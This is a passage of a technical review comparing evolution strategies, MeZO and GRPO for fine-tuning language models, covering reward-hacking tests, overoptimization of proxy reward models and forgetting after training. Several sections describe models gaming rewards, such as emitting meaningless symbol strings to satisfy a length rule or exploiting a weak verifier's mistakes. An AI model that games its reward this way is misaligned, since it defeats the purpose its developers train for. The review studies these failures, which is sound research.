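CMA-ES improved fastest at first, reaching 0.732 on validation problems after 21 steps, but plain ES and ARS ended higher. MeZO made little progress, and even random search scored 16 points higher on MATH500.

The comparison changes several things at once, so it does not by itself establish that populations work better than two-point estimates. If MeZO averaged 48 mirrored pairs per step, its gradient estimate used as many evaluations as plain ES. But MeZO's step shrinks when rewards differ only slightly, while plain ES's does not, because it selects the best candidates.

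Ties between perturbed models are probably not the cause. Cho and Han estimate the probability that two models with right-or-wrong rewards score exactly the same as

$$q \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{4\pi B\,p\,(1-p)(1-\rho)}}$$

where $B$ is the number of questions, $p$ the accuracy, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two models' correct answers. With 300 questions, an accuracy of 0.42 and the correlation of about 0.6 that they measured for a model of this size, only about 5% of pairs would tie. The correlation could be higher for very small perturbations, which would make ties more common.

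Perturbation size and mismatched data are more likely explanations. CMA-ES starts with perturbations of 0.32 per singular value, whereas MeZO normally uses very small ones. ESSA's pseudocode also draws a new batch of questions for each candidate. If the experiments did this too, two equally good models would differ by about 4 percentage points on 300 questions by chance. That difference would hide the effect of a small perturbation but not a large one. The success of random search also suggests that good settings are some distance from the starting point and fairly easy to find.

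Korotyshova and colleagues also argue that gradients work poorly in this space. When they restricted GRPO to the singular values, its best MATH500 score was 0.510, compared with 0.723 for ESSA. But this baseline may have been faulty. With LoRA rank 2, the three smallest learning rates reduced accuracy from 0.398 to zero, although such small rates should hardly change the model. For every rank, the best learning rate was the largest tested, so a higher rate might have done better.

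### EvoPref

*EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) searches for a varied set of models instead of a single best one. It keeps a population of 32 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct and scores each on three objectives: helpfulness according to a reward model, harmlessness according to the safety classifier Llama Guard, and accuracy on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The algorithm favours adapters that no other adapter beats on all objectives, and adapters that differ from the rest. It creates new adapters by adding random noise to existing ones and sometimes blending two of them. Over 50 generations, the adapters write about 410,000 responses to the training prompts.

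With 48 GPU-hours per method and 30 runs each, EvoPref had a median MT-Bench score of 7.62, slightly higher than 7.51 for DPO and 7.58 for ORPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. It used 24 GB of memory per GPU, compared with 40 GB for the other two. The largest difference was in coverage, the share of 50 prompt groups on which a method did well. EvoPref's coverage was 82.5% and ORPO's was 70.0%. However, EvoPref produces over 100 adapters while ORPO produces one model, so the higher coverage may partly come from having more models to choose from.

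Some of the other gains are on tests that overlap with the training objectives. The safety test uses the same Llama Guard classifier as training, and the TruthfulQA test includes the 100 training questions. EvoPref beat ORPO on TruthfulQA by 1.8 points, and a 15-point improvement on those 100 questions alone would produce that margin.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of replacing backpropagation with forward passes, because DPO and ORPO learned from preference pairs, EvoPref learned from three scores, and no PPO or GRPO run used those scores. The closest control is CMA-ES on a weighted sum of the three objectives, which did worse than DPO on all four quality benchmarks. That control is hard to interpret because the paper does not describe which version of CMA-ES it used. The adapters have about 6.8 million parameters, and the full covariance matrix that CMA-ES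 normally tracks would take up about 90 terabytes, so the experiment must have used a simplified version.

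## Tests of reward hacking and run-to-run stability

ZOPrO and ESSA report success mainly as a rise in reward, which can't rule out reward hacking. Qiu and colleagues looked for reward hacking directly and report that ES leads to less of it than reinforcement learning and gives more consistent results from run to run. The abstract of their ICML 2026 version repeats both claims. All of their starting models had been trained with backpropagation, but the ES runs used only forward passes. The rewards came from simple rules, so there was no reward model to train.

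### Countdown and other reasoning tasks

In a Countdown puzzle, the model might have to make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. A correct answer earns most of the reward, and following the requested format earns a small bonus. Qiu and colleagues trained seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 family (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and the Llama 3 family (1 to 8 billion). Each ES run scored 3 million responses, with 30 perturbed models answering 200 training problems at each of 500 updates. PPO and GRPO had the same budget. The researchers measured final accuracy on 2,000 separate problems.

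ES ranked first on every model. Its training curves rise to roughly 14% for the smallest Qwen model and 60% for the 3-billion-parameter one. On the smallest model, three of the reinforcement learning baselines gained 0.4 points or less.

The 2025 version of the paper also states that ES usually needed less than 20% as many responses as reinforcement learning to reach similar accuracy. The revised paper drops this claim from the caption of the training curves, and the ICML abstract no longer lists sample efficiency among the advantages of ES. The revision also added GRPO baselines from VERL, a production-grade training library, and GRPO beat ES on Countdown in a later re-test.

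The evidence that ES needs little tuning is better. The same ES settings worked for all seven models. For PPO and the original GRPO baselines, Qiu and colleagues tried four combinations of learning rate and KL weight on each model and kept the best. Each combination was best for GRPO on at least one model. Four combinations is a small search, though, and the added VERL baselines used standard settings.

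On mathematics problems, ES was competitive but not ahead. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 26.5% over five benchmarks before training and between 45.6% and 48.3% at three ES checkpoints. Three published models trained with PPO or variants of GRPO averaged between 40.8% and 49.6%. Qiu and colleagues had no validation set and picked the ES checkpoints by their benchmark scores, which favours ES slightly. The checkpoints differed a lot on individual tests. On the AIME 2024 competition, two solved 6 of the 30 problems and the third solved 10.

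### The conciseness experiment

The test of reward hacking trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers. Each prompt $x$ had a shortest correct answer $a$, such as "Red" for "Name one primary color". A response $y$ earned

$$R(x,y) = -\,\big|\,\mathrm{len}(y) - \mathrm{len}(a)\,\big|$$

where $\mathrm{len}$ counts characters. The reward ignores content, so "Zzz" scores as well as "Red". This makes hacking easy to provoke and easy to spot.

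The training set had two prompts, an addition problem (3 + 5) and a question about whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. The test set had eight questions of about the same difficulty, and each trained model answered each question 20 times.

Qiu and colleagues ran each setting four times with different random seeds, for 1,000 updates per run. ES used 30 perturbed models and GRPO used 30 responses per prompt, so both methods generated about 60,000 responses. They ran GRPO with eleven KL weights $\beta$ from 0 to 1, and ES with three perturbation sizes $\epsilon$ and no KL penalty. They rescaled the reward so that 1 is a perfect length and 0 is an error of 2,000 characters. The table shows the settings with an average reward above 0.85 and the standard deviations between runs. The last column converts the reward back into characters, assuming the rescaling is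 linear.

| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Hacking seen? | Average length error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, $\beta = 0$ | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes | 266 |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes | 258 |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0.0167$ | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No | 178 |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0.0464$ | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No | 238 |
| ES, $\epsilon = 0.001$ | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No | 222 |
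| ES, $\epsilon = 0.0015$ | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No | 162 |

With the KL weight $\beta$ at 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Larger values of $\beta$ prevented this. ES did not produce such strings at any perturbation size.

ES also reached a given reward with less drift. At $\epsilon = 0.0015$, it had a slightly higher reward than the best GRPO setting and about half the KL divergence. GRPO's KL varied so much that, with four runs per setting, the KL gap could be due to chance. Stronger evidence is that ES gave the best trade-offs between reward and KL across all checkpoints and settings, including a further search over GRPO learning rates.

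The averages leave out the hacked models, so the first two rows describe only the GRPO runs without reward hacking. The table does not show how many of the four runs at each of these settings were hacked. ES showed no hacking in twelve runs, but this is consistent with a true rate of up to about 22% per run.

Neither method made the model very concise. No correct answer in the test set is longer than five characters, yet the best models missed the target length by more than 160 characters on average. A few very long responses could account for much of that average, because most responses from ES models scored close to 1.

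Qiu and colleagues do not report accuracy on the eight test questions, though each has a known answer. They use the KL divergence as a proxy for preserved abilities and write that it correlates strongly with question-answering performance. Counting the right answers would have been the obvious second measure of quality, and would have caught failures milder than strings of symbols, such as short wrong answers.

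The GRPO failures may also have a simpler cause: overly large updates. At learning rates of 0.000002 and 0.000003, GRPO barely changed the model's rewards. It reached high rewards only near the top of the tested range, at 0.000005, with a small KL weight, and Qiu and colleagues note that such settings often break the model. A model that outputs symbols after overly large updates has still hacked the reward, but smaller steps and a longer run could prevent this. The experiment kept the number of updates fixed, so it did not test longer runs.

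The paper's impact statement claims much more than its experiments support. It describes ES as "inherently less susceptible to reward-hacking" than reinforcement learning and concludes that models tuned with ES are less likely to lose their ethical guardrails. The evidence on hacking comes from one length rule and two training prompts, and none of the experiments tested refusals or any other safety behaviour.

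### Variation between runs

Qiu and colleagues write that the standard deviation of GRPO's reward was 15.5 times that of ES. They compared the most variable GRPO setting in the table (0.062) with the least variable ES setting (0.004). The least variable GRPO setting had a standard deviation about 5 times that of the more variable ES setting. With four runs each, chance would not usually produce even this smaller difference, so ES was probably more consistent on this task.

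Greedy decoding is one likely reason ES was consistent in the conciseness test, since it kept sampling noise out of the rewards for the two training prompts. A zeroth-order method that samples its responses would not avoid this noise. Chen and colleagues call the noise from newly generated responses a key failure mechanism of zeroth-order reinforcement learning. The consistency of ES may therefore not carry over to RLHF with sampled responses, where the aim is for responses to be good on average, not only for the most probable response to be good.

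The learning rate could also explain part of the difference. GRPO reached high rewards only at learning rates close to those that break the model, and results that close to failure tend to vary. Comparing each method at its most stable learning rate would be fairer, but GRPO had lower rewards at its more stable learning rates.

Reward normalization also affects stability. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) identifies z-scored rewards as a key ingredient of ES training on reasoning problems. Cho and Han saw collapses under z-scoring with only two mirrored pairs, but the two results are compatible if z-scoring needs a reasonably large population. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* also finds that two-point estimates, the usual choice in supervised zeroth-order tuning, have no advantage when the reward is binary (right or wrong).

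The same study compared ES and GRPO for a different kind of instability, entropy collapse, in which a model concentrates on a few responses and stops exploring. It trained models on GSM8K and DeepScaleR, two sets of mathematics problems. ES raised the share of problems solved in a single attempt, and models trained with ES solved more problems than those trained with GRPO when given several attempts. ES also avoided the entropy collapse that occurred with GRPO. In the ESSA experiments, however, GRPO's entropy tripled during training against the ArmoRM reward model, so GRPO does not always cause entropy collapse.

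A small standard deviation across runs does not guarantee that performance lasts throughout training, because four runs that all decline at the same time would also have a small standard deviation. Liang and colleagues found that both ES and GRPO can peak and then decline when their settings stay fixed.

### The smoothing explanation

Qiu and colleagues attribute the lack of hacking to the objective that ES optimizes. ES follows the gradient of the smoothed reward $J(\theta)$, the average of $R(\theta + \epsilon z)$ over all $z$, so it favours a neighbourhood of parameters where the average reward is high, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes a single parameter setting.

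If a hack works only at a precise setting of the weights, most models with nearby weights score badly, so their average score does little to move ES toward that setting.

The idea comes from Lehman, Chen and colleagues, who studied small networks and toy problems in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017). They trained controllers with about 167,000 weights each for a simulated walking robot. When they perturbed the trained weights, controllers trained with ES kept their performance better than equally good controllers trained with TRPO (a policy-gradient method) or a genetic algorithm.

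Their toy problems had only two parameters, which made the effect of perturbation size visible. In one of them, the reward rises along a path that steadily narrows. Gradient ascent follows the path to the end. ES with large perturbations stops partway because too many of its perturbed copies fall off the sides. As the perturbations shrink, ES gets further and behaves more like gradient ascent.

Another test problem shows a drawback of averaging reward over perturbed copies of a model. The reward is high on a ring and zero inside it. With large perturbations, ES settles in the middle of the ring, because most of the perturbed copies then land on the ring itself. Their average reward is high, but the trained model is the centre of the population and scores zero.

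A calculation in one dimension shows which hacks averaging would remove. Suppose that a hack adds a spike to the reward with height 1 and the shape of a bell curve of width $s$, so that the reward at distance $x$ from the peak is $e^{-x^2/2s^2}$. Averaging over normally distributed perturbations of size $\epsilon$ leaves a peak of height

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + \epsilon^2}}$$

| Width of the spike | Height after averaging |
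|---|---|
| $0.1\,\epsilon$ | 0.10 |
| $0.5\,\epsilon$ | 0.45 |
| $\epsilon$ | 0.71 |
| $3\,\epsilon$ | 0.95 |

Averaging nearly flattens a very narrow reward spike and hardly changes a broad one, whether the spike is a hack or a good solution. Suppose a good solution has a reward of 0.8 and width $3\epsilon$, and a hack has a reward of 1 and width $0.5\epsilon$. Their averaged rewards are 0.76 and 0.45, so ES favors the good solution. If the widths are swapped, the averages are 0.36 for the good solution and 0.95 for the hack, so ES favors the hack by a wider margin than before averaging.

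A real model has billions of parameters, and a spike may be narrow in many directions. The factor then applies once per direction, so a spike with a width of $3\epsilon$ in each of 20 directions keeps only 35% of its height. The smoothing is therefore stronger than in one dimension, but this is true for good solutions as well. Whether it discourages hacks in particular depends on whether they need more precision than honest behaviour does, which the formula does not determine.

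There is some reason to doubt that they do. Familiar RLHF hacks such as long answers and flattery are general habits, which a small change to every weight seems unlikely to remove. ESSA's responses grew 19% longer as their reward rose, although ESSA is also an evolution strategy and used much larger perturbations, in a far smaller search space. Meaningless symbols are probably a more fragile hack, so the conciseness test may have involved the kind that averaging handles best.

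The perturbations are also small compared with how far training can move the model. According to Dailey and colleagues' analysis, one z-scored update moves the model at most $\alpha$ along the gradient on average. In the conciseness runs $\alpha$ was half of $\epsilon$, so 1,000 updates could move the model up to $500\epsilon$ if the gradient kept its direction. Averaging therefore removes only spikes that are very thin compared with that distance. Dailey and colleagues also found that all 30 perturbed models scored worse than the model at the centre for much of a Sudoku run, which means that the central model was not on a broad plateau during that time.

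If smoothing were the explanation, MeZO should benefit too, because it also follows the gradient of an averaged objective and uses perturbations of about the same size.

### Other explanations for the lack of hacking

Qiu and colleagues suggest a second mechanism, based on how each method finds new responses. GRPO samples every token, so it eventually produces an unusual one. If that token earns a high reward, the update makes it more likely. ES draws its random numbers once per perturbed model and then decodes greedily.

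Suppose the base model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering with a meaningless symbol. In 60,000 sampled responses, GRPO would find this hack about six times even if training never made it more likely. ES would find it only if some perturbation made the symbol the model's most probable answer. This difference could explain the result without any smoothing.

If smoothing protects ES from reward hacking, hacking should become more common as $\epsilon$ shrinks, with the reward held equal. If greedy decoding protects it, hacking should appear once ES samples its responses. The published runs cannot distinguish these explanations, because ES always decoded greedily and the step size changed together with $\epsilon$.

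Another check could be done without further training, by adding random perturbations of size 0.001 to the weights of the GRPO models that produced symbols and measuring how quickly the reward falls. Doing the same to GRPO models that scored well without reward hacking would show whether the hacks are more fragile. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their broader hypothesis, that ES smooths a jagged reward landscape, still lacks direct evidence.

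If ES favours solutions that survive changes to the weights, as the smoothing argument suggests, then any hack it finds should also be hard to remove. Qiu and colleagues expect models tuned with ES to be more robust to later fine-tuning, and that would apply to unwanted behaviour as much as to desired behaviour.

### Evidence that flat solutions hack less

Better evidence on flatness comes from methods that use backpropagation. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the reward. Their method adds a penalty on the squared length of the policy gradient:

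$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \gamma\,\big\|\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]\big\|^2$$

The penalty steers training towards flat regions, where the gradient is small. It comes with an argument for why the reward model should be more accurate there. Assume that similar responses never differ by more than $m$ in true reward. Any pair of similar responses whose measured rewards differ by more than some larger number $K$ must then involve an error by the reward model. If a share $p$ of the policy's response pairs is of this kind, the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

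$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(m)\big)^2\, p$$

With $m = 0.5$, $K = 3$ and $p = 0.1$, this is about 0.022. A policy in a flat region should generate fewer such pairs, which lowers the bound.

The experiments fit the argument. In one, a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to solve GSM8K problems from a larger model's verdicts. The gradient norm jumped just as the policy began to fool the judge, and the policy's true accuracy collapsed. The penalty prevented this. In RLHF experiments, the penalized models also won more GPT-judged comparisons than models trained with a KL penalty.

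*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit for image generators. The method takes gradients from a reward flattened by perturbing both the inputs and the parameters. The evaluation relies mostly on other proxy rewards, supported by a small human study.

These results make it more plausible that flatness reduces hacking, but they do not carry over directly to ES. For small perturbations, the objective that ES optimizes is approximately

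$$J(\theta) \approx R(\theta) + \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla^2 R(\theta)\big)$$

The extra term penalizes downward curvature, whereas the method of Ackermann and colleagues penalizes slope. Both favour flat peaks, but they can change a model differently during training. The penalties also differ in strength, because $\gamma$ can be chosen freely while $\epsilon$ must be set to a value at which ES can learn.

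Ackermann and colleagues also say that their theory covers only sharp errors. It does not show that the method avoids regions where the reward is flat but wrong, as with a reward model that always prefers longer answers. The theory assumes a continuous space of responses, although text is discrete.

### Testing against a gold reward model

The experiment that would reveal the most about hacking under ES has already been run with other methods. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained policies against a proxy reward model while tracking their scores from a "gold" model that stood in for human judges. The gold model is usually much larger than the proxy, to mimic how human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023).

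Gao and colleagues compared two ways of optimizing the proxy. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The change in the gold score then follows

$$\text{best-of-}n:\; d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad \text{reinforcement learning}:\; d\,(a - b \log d)$$

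with separate constants $a$ and $b$ for each method. The first constant describes how quickly the gold score rises at the start, and the second how strongly overoptimization pulls it down. Larger proxies overoptimize less, and so do proxies with more training data.

Best-of-$n$ is a forward-only method, since it works without computing gradients or changing the weights, but it still overoptimizes the proxy. Removing backpropagation is therefore not enough to prevent reward hacking, and any protection that ES offers has to come from something more specific, such as averaging over neighbours. Removing the reward model is not enough either. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar decline under DPO at high KL divergence.

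No one appears to have published a run that trains with ES or MeZO against a proxy reward model and scores the result with a gold model. In such a run, ES should have a higher gold score than GRPO at the same proxy score if it hacks less. If it only moves more slowly, it should follow the same curve of gold score against proxy score as GRPO but stop earlier.

In experiments on image generators, *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that a KL penalty slowed reward growth, but that runs with and without it showed similar hacking once they reached comparable rewards. The conciseness experiment compares ES and GRPO at similar rewards.

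*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version of the design that needs no specially trained gold model. A language model, the verifier, checks responses to medical and science questions against a list of criteria, and a panel of stronger judges serves as the reference. The study trained policies against a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel 76 to 82% of the time, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed 92% of the time. With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. The two scores stayed close together when the verifier was strong.

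That study also tracked the share of criteria newly credited during training that the panel would have rejected. With the strong verifier, this share stayed between 15 and 28% and did not rise. Repeating this with ES would show whether it exploits a weak verifier's mistakes as readily as reinforcement learning does. For a fair comparison, ES would have to run with both sampled and greedy responses, at several perturbation sizes, and with enough seeds to estimate how often hacking occurs. The training runs would use most of the compute, because the reference judges only need to score saved checkpoints.

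## Forgetting and drift measured in the trained models

Training a model on one objective can damage abilities that the objective does not measure. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when the damage is severe. In RLHF, the abilities at risk include refusing dangerous requests, mathematics and coding. Several 2026 studies compared how much forgetting ES and GRPO cause and how far each method moves the weights. All of the studies started from models trained with backpropagation, and the GRPO runs also used it. The rewards came from rules that check answers rather than from a reward model.

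### A re-test of ES against GRPO

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares the ES method of Qiu and colleagues with GRPO on two small models. Each run used 200 training examples, with 30 perturbed models for ES and 30 responses per prompt for GRPO. The table shows peak validation accuracy in percent. OlympiadBench contains competition problems that are harder than those in MATH.

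| Task | Qwen2.5-1.5B: ES | GRPO | Llama-3.2-1B: ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 53.0 | 56.4 | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| GSM8K | 77.4 | 80.4 | 55.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH | 59.1 | 63.2 | 32.2 | 35.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.2 | 18.2 | 5.6 | 5.9 |

GRPO won seven of the eight comparisons. Abdi and colleagues describe ES as within 3 to 4 points of GRPO, but the gap for Llama on Countdown was 22 points.

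Qiu and colleagues had found the opposite ranking on Countdown. In the 2025 version of their paper, ES scored 37.3% on the same Qwen model and 16.8% on the same Llama model, while GRPO with 30 responses per prompt scored 14.8% and 13.0%. In the re-test, GRPO scored 42 points higher on Qwen and 25 points higher on Llama, while ES scored 16 points higher on Qwen and 2 points lower on Llama, so most of the reversal comes from a stronger GRPO baseline. Training length may explain part of it, since Qiu and colleagues gave every method the same fixed budget of responses, while Abdi and colleagues trained GRPO until its validation accuracy levelled off. The higher ES score on Qwen is probably partly due to a chat template and a different 16-bit number format, both of which Abdi and colleagues found helpful.

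ES did better on a larger and newer model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| BoolQ | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

By the study's estimate, however, 100 steps of ES took 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO, and 300 steps took 11 times as much. When *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* matched the two methods on computation, GRPO had the higher average single-attempt accuracy on all four models. ES can reach GRPO's accuracy but seems to need more computation.

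### What the models lost

Abdi and colleagues tested for forgetting by tracking Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on HellaSwag while it trained on Countdown. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible ending for a short passage. With ES, Countdown accuracy came close to its maximum after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that and ended about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed level.

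Their GRPO runs had a small KL penalty and their ES runs had none, which could have favoured GRPO. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* removed this difference by switching the penalty off. It trained Qwen3-4B on the four tasks one after another, with 100 ES steps per task. After each task, it measured two abilities that the training did not target: general knowledge, using the multiple-choice test MMLU, and instruction following, using IFEval.

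| After training on | MMLU: ES | MMLU: GRPO | IFEval: ES | IFEval: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.5 | 77.5 | 79.7 | 79.7 |
| Countdown | 77.0 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Mathematics | 76.2 | 77.5 | 82.6 | 80.6 |
| Chemistry | 74.6 | 78.0 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| BoolQ | 73.8 | 78.3 | 81.9 | 78.4 |

ES lost 3.7 points on MMLU, while GRPO gained 0.8. On IFEval, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. The MMLU result deserves more weight because MMLU has 14,042 questions, which gives a score near 77% a standard error of about 0.4 points. IFEval has only 541 prompts and a standard error of about 1.7 points, so its changes could be due to chance.

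Models trained with ES also lost some of the accuracy they had just gained. Averaged over three seeds, Countdown accuracy fell from 74.5% after Countdown training to 64.9% at the end of the sequence, though the final figure varied by about 9 points between seeds. On Llama-3.2-3B, with one seed, it fell from 37.4% to 20.3%. With GRPO, Countdown accuracy rose slightly on both models over the same stages. The study calls ES with 100 steps per task "comparatively stable", but it was stable only compared with the study's 300-step runs, not compared with GRPO.

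The KL measurements show why testing only on the training task can mislead. After Countdown training, the median KL divergence on Countdown prompts was 0.20 for ES and 0.38 for GRPO, in line with the low KL that Qiu and colleagues reported for ES on their conciseness task. On chemistry prompts, which neither method had trained on yet, the median was 0.14 for ES and 0.01 for GRPO. Over the whole sequence, off-task drift averaged 53% of on-task drift for ES and 23% for GRPO. The standard deviations across the three seeds were 41 and 11 percentage points, so the size of this gap is very uncertain.

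### The random-walk account

A short calculation predicts how far ES moves the weights. Take a direction in parameter space that has no effect on the reward. The perturbations $z_i$ along that direction are then independent of the z-scored rewards $A_i$. One ES update moves the model along it by

$$\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i z_i$$

Given the rewards, this is a sum of independent normal variables, with mean 0 and variance $\frac{\alpha^2}{N^2}\sum_i A_i^2$. Z-scoring forces $\sum_i A_i^2 = N$, so the variance is always $\alpha^2/N$. Each step draws new perturbations, so the variances add up over $T$ steps. If nearly all of the $d$ directions are of this kind, the total squared change in the weights is

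$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_T - \theta_0\|^2 \approx \frac{\alpha^2\, d\, T}{N}$$

The formula describes a random walk, in which the distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, and it has no fitted parameters. The table compares its predictions with the measured distances for Qwen3-4B, using $\alpha = 0.00075$, $N = 30$ and $d$ = 4 billion.

| ES steps | Predicted distance | Measured distance | GRPO's distance at the same stage |
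|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.6 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 122.5 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 150.0 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 173.2 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

Longer runs of 500 steps on this model and on Llama-3.2-3B also stayed within 4% of the predicted growth in squared distance, so almost all of the weight change in ES is noise unrelated to the task. The exceptions were the small normalization layers, where many weights moved quickly and then stopped, as they would if the reward constrained them.

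This also explains the other geometric differences. After Countdown training, 88% of the weights in the GRPO model had changed by no more than 0.00001, compared with 4% in the ES model. Abdi and colleagues found the same contrast, and after 500 steps their ES model had moved about 1,000 times as far as their GRPO model. The ratio was about 100 in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* and 41 to 44 in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. It varies this much because it depends on the settings of both methods. The formula predicts an ES distance of about 80 for Abdi and colleagues' run, so their GRPO model must have moved only about 0.08.

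The damage from an update depends on its direction as well as its distance. When *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* pushed a trained model further along each method's update direction, the GRPO direction lowered MMLU and IFEval scores faster per unit of distance than the ES direction, which behaved much like a random one. ES still does more damage in practice because it moves the model about a thousand times as far.

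### The path between the two solutions

The same study interpolated linearly between the final ES and GRPO weights and tested the models a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along. Accuracy on the four training tasks stayed close to or above a linear interpolation of the two endpoints' scores, so no region of low accuracy separates the two solutions. The random-walk account predicts this, since most of the distance between them lies in directions that don't affect these tasks.

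The study's measured cosines are evidence against its view that the ES update is roughly the same useful movement as gradient descent plus noise. If the ES update after Countdown were the GRPO update plus random noise, the cosine between the two would be about 1/87, or 0.011. The measured value was 0.0001. That is well above the 0.00002 typical of two random directions, but it means that ES moved only about 1% as far along GRPO's direction as GRPO did. ES seems to have found a largely different way of solving the task. Comparing two GRPO runs with different seeds would show how much overlap to expect.

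### Replies to the forgetting result

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* disputes that large drift causes forgetting. It trained three models on GSM8K and measured the average change on five other tasks.

| Model | One attempt: ES | One attempt: GRPO | 32 attempts: ES | 32 attempts: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0 | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.4 | +2.3 | +2.2 | −1.6 |
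| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

In the columns for 32 attempts, a problem counts as solved if any attempt was right. ES did little or no harm by either measure, although GRPO did better on a single attempt. The study suggests that Abdi and colleagues' model had overfitted its 200 training examples, and notes that they used one model, one training task and one held-out benchmark.

Smaller drift is an equally good explanation. Under the random-walk formula, a typical weight moves by $\alpha\sqrt{T/N}$, which varies widely between runs. GSM8K has 7,473 training problems, so two passes in batches of 64 take about 234 steps.

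| Run | $\alpha$ | Steps | Typical random change per weight | Effect on held-out ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, GSM8K | 0.00025 | 234 | 0.0007 | Little or none |
| *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, first task | 0.00075 | 100 | 0.0014 | MMLU down 0.5 points |
| Abdi and colleagues, Countdown | 0.0005 | 500 | 0.0020 | HellaSwag down about 10% |
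| *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, four tasks | 0.00075 | 400 | 0.0027 | MMLU down 3.7 points |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the models and benchmarks differ, but the two runs with the least drift also had the least forgetting. Training on 200 examples with the smaller step size, or on all of GSM8K with the larger one, would separate the effect of drift from that of overfitting.

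*Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* (2026), a second reply, describes the effect as performance drift because scores on earlier tasks often recover as ES training continues, and reports that reinforcement learning can cause it too. This recovery seems inconsistent with the steady decline on HellaSwag, so the pattern probably depends on the task. Cognizant's *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026) presents forgetting as a problem that new research has fixed. Cognizant's AI lab also developed the ES method of Qiu and colleagues, so independent replication would be valuable.

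*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) studied supervised fine-tuning with backpropagation and found that settings with similar gains on a new task can differ greatly in how much the model forgets. Models forgot less with lower learning rates and smaller batches. None of the studies above searched for the ES settings that minimize forgetting at a given task accuracy, so they show that ES at common settings can cause more forgetting than GRPO, but not how much of the extra forgetting is unavoidable.

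### What this could mean for preference training

No one appears to have measured forgetting after ES training against a preference reward model, so the following is inferred from runs with task rewards. The random-walk argument applies whatever the source of the reward, because it requires only z-scored rewards and many directions in weight space that don't affect the reward. For example, if the training prompts ask for help with essays and code, a change that makes the model worse at refusing dangerous requests would not affect its reward, so nothing would stop ES from drifting that way. The same change would not affect the reward under GRPO either, but GRPO moves the weights far less.

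MeZO should drift too, but its steps are not z-scored, so the amount of drift depends on how noisy the objective is. It should therefore drift less when trained on fixed preference pairs than on newly generated responses.

Random noise in the weights weakens safety behaviour. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added noise to every weight of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured how often it complied with harmful requests. The rate rose from 8.3% without noise to 22.3% at the highest noise level, according to one classifier, and two other measures also rose. At the lowest noise level, average accuracy on eleven general tasks fell by 2.9 points and the three measures of compliance rose by 3 to 4 points. ES lowered Qwen3-4B's MMLU score by a similar amount, so it might have weakened refusals by a few points as well. The comparison is loose, because the models and benchmarks differ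 and ES drift is not pure noise.

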